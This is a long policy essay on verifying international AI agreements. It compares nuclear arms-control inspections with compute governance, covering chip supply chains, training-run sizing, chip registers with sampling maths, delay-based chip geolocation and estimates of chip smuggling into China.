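A complete inventory of AI and cyber weapons, like the inventories under New START, could destroy much of the value of the weapons it lists. A missile still works after its owner tells a rival where it is, but a hacking tool that relies on an unknown flaw in a program becomes useless once the software company learns of the flaw and repairs it. A rival that learns how a military model recognises targets may be able to fool the model, and an inspector who receives a model for testing could keep a copy.

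Earlier treaties had milder versions of this problem. A mobile missile is safe only while the enemy doesn't know where it is. According to Baker, START I let either side suspend almost the whole verification system if it had to disperse its nuclear forces in a crisis. In biological defence, a full list of the diseases a country vaccinates its soldiers against would help an enemy choose one that isn't on it.

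In all these cases, the damage depends on what the state has to declare. The superpowers told each other where their missile bases were but kept warhead designs secret. An AI treaty could likewise require states to declare their data centres and chips without listing their models or cyber weapons. Some governments may consider the location of a data centre sensitive, but the data centre would still work if a rival knew where it was. This objection is therefore much stronger against a treaty on cyber weapons or military models than against a cap on training.

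### Civilian and military uses

Ships, rockets and nuclear reactors all have both civilian and military applications, and all have been subject to arms-control agreements. Being "dual-use" in this sense is therefore not enough to explain why AI is difficult to control, although people often give it as the reason. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) therefore replaces the single label with two variables.

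The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, how similar the production processes are, and where armed forces deploy the technology. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian drones. When distinguishability is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

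The other variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is low for long-range rockets and high for ships. Inspecting a more integrated technology exposes more information unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies on both variables and used case studies to examine how these affected attempts at arms control:

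| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: technology creates few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspections, but need less intrusive ones |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states need intensive inspections and can usually tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: states need intensive inspections but can't tolerate them |

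They call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone" and found almost no agreements there. Nuclear technology is in the bottom-left corner. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors have to look closely. But close inspection reveals little about the country's other weapons or industries, which helps explain why so many states have accepted IAEA inspections.

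By these definitions, AI in general belongs in the dead zone. The same model can answer customers' emails and help an army plan its logistics, and one data centre can serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency. An agreement is still possible, and Vaynman and Volpe stress that politics also affects the outcome. Researchers who already know which negotiations failed may also find it easier to see the technology as unsuitable. Still, Vaynman and Volpe's framework gives a better reason to doubt that nuclear inspections would work for AI than the fact that both technologies are dual-use.

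A treaty could cover only the largest training runs, though, rather than AI in general. Few facilities can carry out those runs, so the rule would concern a less integrated activity. A size limit could apply to both military and civilian runs, and an inspector would then need to know only how much computing a run used. The two variables would still matter, but inspectors would have to distinguish permitted runs from banned ones, and whether verification could work might differ from one rule to another.

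### Can governments answer for private firms?

Private companies lead AI development, whereas states built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) observes that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than governments and international bodies can write regulations. A government might promise that no dangerous model will leave its territory, but a company could release one before officials understand what it can do. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of such a capability.

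Private ownership by itself is not a new problem for verification. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants that belong to companies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into commercial chemical factories. The rocket-motor plant in Utah that Soviet inspectors monitored belonged to Hercules, an American company. Firms and governments did worry about the commercial effects. During the NPT negotiations, states without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. According to Baker, the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offer to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants reportedly helped a great deal.

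More unusually, AI companies may know much more than the officials who have to answer for them. According to Panda and McKeon, writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks civilian activities inside a state, whereas arms-control verification lets states check one another's compliance with an agreement. A government that can't monitor its own companies would struggle to make a credible declaration under either system. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, and should come before international frameworks.

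### Progress between inspections

Inspectors who visit monthly may catch a three-month training run while it is under way, but they may miss someone adapting an existing model to a forbidden purpose, which may take only a few days. Late detection is also less useful than it is for nuclear material. If inspectors discover that plutonium is missing, the state may still have to turn it into a bomb, and someone may be able to recover it. A finished model is ready to use, and its owner can hide copies almost anywhere.

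States have dealt with short intervals before by monitoring continuously, as they did at Votkinsk and as the IAEA does with cameras. The equivalent for AI would be an instrument that records what chips do between inspectors' visits.

The rules themselves may be harder to keep up to date. Negotiations on START I lasted from 1982 to 1991. After the IAEA's failure in Iraq, states took six years to agree on the text of the Additional Protocol, and each then had to ratify it separately. In Baker's account, the original safeguards overlooked secret facilities partly because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would report them and that most states would find a complete nuclear fuel cycle too difficult to build. Those assumptions failed over two decades, but assumptions about AI might fail within two years.

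Baker's remedy is to give the inspecting body flexible powers from the start. IAEA members could approve some changes, such as new inspection equipment, by majority vote, and these spread much faster than changes that required ratification. An AI body could similarly adjust a FLOP threshold without a new treaty. But governments would then be agreeing to limits they couldn't foresee, on a technology they may regard as vital to their security. Great powers might insist on a veto, which would slow the process again.

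### How far does the record answer the sceptics?

Baker's 2023 report makes the most detailed case that these difficulties are manageable. It covers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that the chips have built-in verification mechanisms, such as an activity log that reveals tampering. Baker asks whether each objection that states raised to nuclear inspections would be a bigger problem for AI. He counts a difficulty as manageable if states faced a similar or greater one in a nuclear agreement that they adopted and that worked.

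Baker expects the main objections to concern secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents. The superpowers let inspectors stand next to covered warheads, so they might tolerate an inspector near a covered computer. By a rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. As for precedents, every strong nuclear verification system began as a weaker one. The IAEA first covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

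The argument depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on states setting up a limited verification system that they can expand later. Much of what sceptics think is impossible falls under the engineers' task. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for checking software or AI hardware. If engineers solve this problem, the remaining political obstacles look about as large as those states have already overcome. This conclusion is useful, but it doesn't establish how likely the engineers are to succeed.

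The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it looks. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type, but few states have tested those systems. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT, nearly always before accepting an Additional Protocol. In Iran, the one known exception, inspectors detected undeclared activities but couldn't establish the details. Neither superpower seems to have tried to build far more long-range weapons than its treaties allowed. Verification may have deterred them, or they may have had little to gain from cheating.

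States can sometimes make verification easier by changing the thing they want to verify. The INF Treaty, for example, included ways to tell the permitted SS-25 missile from the banned SS-20. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the shelter roofs at an SS-25 base and display the missiles to satellites. Inspectors could also use radiation detectors to tell an SS-25's single warhead from an SS-20's three. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979 but never ratified, required some bombers that carried cruise missiles to look different from those that did not.

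Distinguishability therefore depends partly on what states agree to. They could agree to keep military AI on separate hardware, to do large training runs only in dedicated facilities, or to limit particular weapon platforms instead of the models inside them. A state that did its permitted training in one building would have to explain a second building full of the same chips. But visible differences worked well for missiles because they were hard to undo in secret. An operator can change a computer's software in minutes, so an agreed set-up would prove little unless something prevented or recorded such changes.

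Panda and McKeon warn against designing verification around the worst case. They point out that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and that similar fears about rogue superintelligence, or a rival crossing some threshold first, now dominate thinking about AI. No treaty could meet a standard that required inspectors to rule out every conceivable violation. American officials defending the INF Treaty in 1988 used a more practical one, which was that the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator any benefit.

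By that standard, inspectors could miss a training run slightly above the cap without making the agreement worthless. But the standard depends on what counts as significant. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to greatly amplify a state's power. If one secret run could produce a decisive advantage, the worst case would matter most, and the warning against focusing on it would lose much of its force. If military advantage comes gradually, from many models and years of putting them to use, imperfect verification may be good enough.

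### Is the nuclear comparison the problem?

A more basic criticism is that arms control based on counting and capping does not suit AI. A warhead limit works because the danger is in the stockpile, whereas much of the danger from a general-purpose technology comes from how people use and combine systems that they also have good reasons to own. On this view, a treaty has no single quantity to limit, and even a perfectly verified cap might leave the most harmful uses unaffected. AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear analogy on similar grounds.

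The criticism is convincing against a cap on the number of models, or any attempt to treat them like warheads. It is less convincing against arms control as a whole, because states have also agreed to ban events and to abolish entire classes of weapon. A limit on the size of training runs resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit on the size of explosions, but a training run sends no signal across borders comparable to that of a nuclear explosion. An international network of about 300 stations monitors for nuclear explosions and detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

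In *Foreign Affairs*, Panda and LaRoche argue that AI writers view the nuclear record too favourably. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under intense American pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and got it. Panda and LaRoche also argue that AI will be harder to govern because its components are more difficult to track, companies lead its development, and it is spreading through nearly every part of the economy.

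This contradicts Baker less than it might seem to, because Baker asks how often inspectors detected violations, while Panda and LaRoche ask why states did or didn't end up with nuclear weapons. Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration in 1992, but it still built a bomb. Better detection would not have removed the need for pressure, guarantees or force, and the same would probably be true of AI.

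The essay also points out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into lasting political support for oversight. Baker made a similar observation in 2023, when AI security was a fairly low priority for most governments, and thought states might accept more burdensome verification if the risks became more pressing.

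## Why do chips look easier to control than AI itself?

An AI model is a file that its owner can copy, hide or alter in minutes, while the chips that produce it are manufactured objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a more practical target for governance than data, algorithms or finished models because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few firms dominate the supply chain. They rate compute "high" on all four properties and give no "high" ratings to the other inputs they compare, which are data, algorithms and skilled researchers.

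### What the properties mean

Compute is detectable because frontier training needs so much equipment, electricity and cooling. Sastry and colleagues describe an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts even before networking, storage and cooling. Facilities on this scale need permits and grid connections. They cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023, so an inspector would have had fairly few places to look.

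Finding a large data centre is easier than working out what it is for, because most contain general-purpose computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would raise a false alarm. A state could also make a data centre harder to find by building it underground or inside another industrial site.

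Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Chips also have limited capacity, so one user's computation leaves less for everyone else. Algorithms have neither feature, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. By contrast, a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

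But whoever has a chip controls who can use it, so a government can exclude users only while the chips are with a company it can regulate. After a sale abroad, the buyer has that control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that developers can get around checks based on hardware location by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

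Compute can be measured because chips can be counted and each model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and certain fields.

Concentration is less likely to last than the other three properties. Chips will always be physical objects, but the number of companies able to make them could change.

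### Who makes AI chips?

The first bottleneck is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor is unlikely to appear quickly. Older machines can still make fairly advanced chips at a higher cost, as China's chips for Huawei phones showed in 2023.

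Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC had 70.4 per cent of the foundry market in the last quarter of 2025 and Samsung came second with 7.1 per cent, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Those figures include simple chips for cars and household appliances. Frontier AI chips need the most advanced processes, which the industry labels 5 nanometres and below. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95 per cent of the world's capacity for these processes.

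TSMC does have competitors. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that China's SMIC, the third-largest foundry by revenue, is also narrowing the gap with Samsung. But SMIC earns much of its revenue from older processes, so its rank is weak evidence of its ability to make frontier AI chips.

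A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. AI chips therefore include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Only three firms make HBM, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nearly all high-end AI chips use TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS.

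Memory and packaging are much more specific to AI than fabrication is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Wafers are the silicon discs on which foundries make chips, and phones and PCs need them too. But the same four companies used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, and they take 80 to 85 per cent of capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging technology. A government that wanted to control AI chips without disrupting the phone industry could therefore start with memory and packaging. It would also have less to monitor, since Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at about 600,000 wafers for chips produced in 2025, compared with more than 3 million advanced logic wafers.

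Current shortages show how hard it is to add capacity at these steps. By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

Nvidia dominates AI chip design, but less than the usual figures would lead readers to think. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor most developers use for AI, at over 90 per cent. That market excludes TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, and TPUs provide almost 4 million of that. Google's TPUs alone are nearly a fifth of the world total, so Nvidia can't have 90 per cent of all AI compute.

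Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The important firms are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a handful of governments could monitor or stop the production of frontier chips. Competition from Intel and Samsung would hardly change this, because both are based in those countries. A competitive Chinese industry would change it much more, and Ansari warns that the period in which concentration makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter. The other three governments are American allies or partners, which helps Washington restrict exports to China but gives China less reason to trust a treaty that depends on the same firms.

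### How big is a training run?

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is five times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, and about 25 times the estimated size of the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips together must perform:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second

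If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the developer needs about 145,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips draw about 200 megawatts.

The speed is realistic for an H100, which can theoretically perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so the calculation assumes they achieve 40 per cent of this. In a similar calculation, Sastry and colleagues assume 30 per cent, which would raise the requirement to about 195,000 chips and 270 megawatts.

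The power figure also seems reasonable. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. That leaves about a tenth of a kilowatt per chip in the estimate for networking and cooling, which is modest, but servers don't always run at full power and newer chips do more work per watt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate from January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. At that rate, the same run would need only about 100 megawatts. The true figure could be half the original estimate or a third above it, but either way the developer would need a very large industrial facility.

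The size of the run makes much more difference than these assumptions. With the original inputs, 100 days of training would require:

| Training run | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (estimate for GPT-4) | 5,800 | 8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 203 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. The largest run in the table is about twenty times that level, while a repeat of GPT-4's training would fall slightly below it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous runs get smaller, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. Efficiency gains make these facilities harder to find over time.

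A violator could also use fewer chips for longer, but a single 10-megawatt facility would take about five and a half years to complete the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. The violator could instead divide the work among twenty such facilities. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute might become harder to detect if training across many data centres became practical.

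### How far does the comparison with uranium hold?

Hatz finds that researchers who favour controlling inputs treat the chip supply chain as the counterpart of fissile material. Sastry and colleagues develop the comparison in an appendix and are fairly candid about its limits. The main points are:

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Slow and expensive, in enrichment plants | Slow and expensive, in foundries |
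| Measure of quality | Percentage of uranium-235 | Operations per second or per watt |
| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb | About 145,000 H100s for 100 days, for the run above |
| Physical signs | Radiation and stray particles | Buildings, electricity use and heat |
| Civilian uses | Few, mainly research reactors and medical isotopes | Search, translation, science and much else |
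| After use | A bomb uses up its material | The chips are free for another run |
| Product | Each bomb needs more material | The owner can copy the model at almost no cost |

In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment and material. Each item of specialised equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chip-making have only one. Chips are also harder to smuggle in the quantities that matter. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the equipment for the run above would weigh more than 2,000 tonnes, while a smuggler could carry enough uranium for a bomb in the boot of a car.

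Chips' lack of radiation is a disadvantage for verification, but perhaps less at borders than inside facilities. Highly enriched uranium emits only weak radiation, which a smuggler can shield. Radiation is much more useful to inspectors at a nuclear plant, who can use it to measure how much uranium a container holds and how enriched it is, whereas they would have no comparable signal to measure from chips.

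Civilian use is a larger problem, because a country with 100,000 AI chips may simply have a successful internet company, whereas a large stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself. Controls on AI chips could still exempt most computing, including phones and laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Even so, regulators would be dealing mainly with legitimate users.

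Training a model doesn't use up chips the way building a bomb uses up uranium, and this may be the difference that matters most for verification. If inspectors find all of a state's declared uranium in place, they know that none of it has gone into a bomb. But a state could use its chips for a forbidden training run between two inspections, and the inspectors would still find every chip in place.

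For this reason chips are more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than like uranium. Sastry and colleagues also make this comparison, with the data centre as the enrichment plant. A centrifuge enriches a certain amount of uranium per year, just as a chip performs a certain number of operations per second, so inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to produce a dangerous amount of enriched uranium or computation. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on this kind of estimate. It limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges for enrichment and a small stock of enriched uranium, so that its breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for a bomb, would be about a year. A limit on chips could similarly lengthen the time needed for a forbidden training run. But inspectors in Iran could also measure the uranium that the centrifuges produced, whereas a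 data centre produces a file, which can't be measured in the same way.

A leak of that file is also more damaging than a leak of a bomb design, which is of little use to someone without uranium or plutonium. A thief can run stolen weights without repeating the training. Chip controls therefore depend on developers keeping their weights secure, whereas uranium controls still work after the physics is public.

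### Does a chip count measure danger?

A chip count measures how much a state could compute, not how much danger it poses. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories.

The usual reply is that verification only has to track an input that a violator can't do without, and doesn't have to measure danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accordingly begins its technical arguments for using compute in verification with the claim that compute is necessary, ahead of the four properties. If a treaty bans training runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a state with 10,000 H100s would need about four years to break the rule, whatever its intentions. The IAEA reasons similarly about uranium. A state with much less than 25 kg of uranium-235, and no plutonium, would struggle to build a bomb, though having 25 kg doesn't prove that a state is building one.

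The reply is convincing for states with few chips but much weaker for states with many. Google alone has enough compute for more than thirty runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at once. Counting American chips could not show that the United States was observing the limit, because its legitimate stock is many times larger than a violation would require. Chip counts are therefore more useful for keeping advanced AI from states that don't yet have it than for verifying a cap on states that do.

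Inspectors would still need a count of chips to verify a cap on the leading states, because they can only monitor the use of chips they know about. The count would also have to be quite accurate. In January 2026, 145,000 H100s were about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a 1 per cent error could conceal enough chips for a frontier training run.

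## Can AI chips be counted and located?

To count AI chips accurately, an inspector has to know where they went after leaving the factory. An export agency or a treaty body could find out by keeping a register of chips, much as governments register cars. The United States has no such register for the chips its companies sell abroad. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American export filings show how many chips a customer has bought, but the rules don't generally require customers to keep an inventory of the ones they still have.

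### From the factory to the data centre

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a chip register that begins at the foundry. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, so monitors could watch the production lines and count the wafers that came off them. The wafers then go to other plants for cutting and packaging, which are less concentrated, so the monitors would need a secure record of each handover. If a batch disappeared, the last holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its buyer, the register would link the chip's unique ID to that owner.

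A state could try to cheat at the start of this chain, for example by hiding chip-making machines inside a declared factory. Baker suggests guarding against this by verifying the building's design to detect secret rooms. A wholly secret factory is less of a worry for now, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could hide a plant complex enough to make frontier chips. But a complete register would need China's cooperation, since American export records don't cover the AI chips that Chinese companies make at home.

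The register also has to stay accurate after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many more small resellers. Each transfer would need a report, preferably from both parties so that a seller couldn't invent a buyer. American law already applies to foreign resellers, but Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips.

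A dishonest owner could also report working chips as broken and sell them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. To prevent such sales, owners would have to hand over their broken chips. Baker also proposes inspecting the facilities that destroy retired chips, in case someone removes chips before they are shredded.

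### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on the register is missing. An inspector who picks one serial number at random has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding that chip in place. The probability that *n* random picks are all in place is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

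1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The formula assumes that the picks are independent, which is very nearly true when the stock is much larger than the sample.

| Share of declared chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
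|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

For a given share of missing chips, the total number of chips hardly affects the result. The 100-day training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example would take 145,000 H100s, or 2.9 per cent of a stock of 5 million. If someone removed that many, about 100 checks would probably reveal it. If they removed only 1,000, an inspector would need about 15,000 checks. Sampling is therefore very good at detecting diversion on the scale of a frontier training run but poor at detecting small-scale smuggling.

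Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, randomly select exported chips by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Failure to return a chip would trigger an investigation. These requests could quickly test some of the more dramatic smuggling claims. According to a 2025 Atlantic Council article, half the AI chips shipped to Malaysia that May ended up in China. If so, five random requests from that month's shipments would have had a 97 per cent chance of selecting at least one diverted chip.

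The formula also assumes that inspectors can recognise a missing chip. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly deceived inspectors with dummy servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. If dummies fool an inspector half the time, the 95 per cent chance in the first example falls to 78 per cent, and if they always work, it falls to zero. Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching on some of the equipment and verifying the chips' identities cryptographically, a test that a dummy can't pass.

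### Shavit's use of sampling

Shavit proposes sampling chips to find any that took part in a forbidden training run. Each chip would save a record of its work at random times. Inspectors would check a sampled chip's serial number, read its records and look for physical tampering. They could do this at the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site. A large run would leave records on thousands of chips, and inspectors would need to find only one of those chips.

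Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly does a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, it needs about 3,800 of them, or 3.8 per cent of its stock. Shavit assumes each chip saves one record every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips used would hold at least one by the end. Each random check would have roughly a 3.6 per cent chance of finding evidence. For a 90 per cent chance overall, inspectors would need to check about 63 chips a month, or roughly 770 a year. The company would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors would then sample each chip more often during the run.

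The calculation covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because records from the early part of a forbidden run look like those from a permitted one. Several companies could also each lend a few chips to a joint run, so international inspectors would have to treat the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take about 232,000 checks a year if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. By Epoch AI's estimate, those chips would provide about twice the AI compute the world had in January 2026, so the scheme still looks practical.

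### Chips that nobody declared

Sampling cannot detect chips that were never on the register. If a state declares 100,000 chips and hides another 50,000, all the declared chips will be in place, so *f* in the formula is zero. The chance of finding a violation is then also zero, however many chips the inspector checks.

This would be a serious problem for any register that started now. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent figure from Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, a state that had collected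 a seventh of them could do the 100-day run.

Inspectors would have to find such chips by other means, such as satellite images, sales records and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner is hiding the facility, nobody can rule out secret clusters equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Older chips become less important as newer ones improve, so the gap would shrink over time if the register captured all new production.

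### Timing a signal

A remote check on a chip's location could supplement physical inspections. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

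5 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond = 1,000 kilometres

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the area by combining measurements from several servers.

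Whether this is precise enough depends on where the server is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, whose nearest point is well over 1,000 kilometres away. A reply to a server in Hanoi would have to arrive in about a millisecond to rule out China, because the border is less than 200 kilometres from the city.

An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look closer is harder because no signal can travel faster than light. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore describes timing as harder to fake than a GPS reading or an internet address. But inspectors may have to allow for slow connections, which a cheat could exploit. If they accept any reply to Singapore within 30 milliseconds, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could in theory meet the limit over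 a fast private cable. An attacker might also take control of the timing server or extract the chip's secret key. Shavit notes that hardware security experts generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to a chip to be able to defeat its protections, so a treaty would still need inspectors to check for tampering.

Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald think a working system could be ready in about a year, with the chip software costing less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years and called the method relatively imprecise.

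Timing can locate a chip only when it is switched on and connected to a network. Smugglers who divert a shipment before the chips are installed can prevent them from ever responding. A chip that doesn't respond could be in China, but it could also be broken, in a warehouse or in a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet. A register would help because officials could see which chips had stopped responding and ask for their return.

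A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), says Nvidia chips can sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". An inspector would need the cloud company's customer records to identify the user.

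### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The Institute for Progress, another think tank, arrived at 276,000 for 2026 by assuming that 4 per cent of the chips American companies planned to produce would be smuggled.

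The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as 290,000 to 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips up to the end of 2025. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes to Epoch AI a figure of about two million advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. That is above the range, so the two figures may measure different things.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks the production and destinations of AI chips, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, but it did not publish a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* divides the estimate by the power rating of a single chip to get 1.5 million newer B200s or about 2.1 million H200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes the rest of the server, networking and cooling, the number would be considerably lower,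 or about 1.1 million at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier for H100s.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, counting chips bought legally, smuggled in, made at home and used remotely. A separate estimate, based on the computing that Chinese AI models needed, came to nearly the same figure. That agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten and names smuggling and remote use as the main sources of error. Even an exact total would not show how many of the chips were smuggled.

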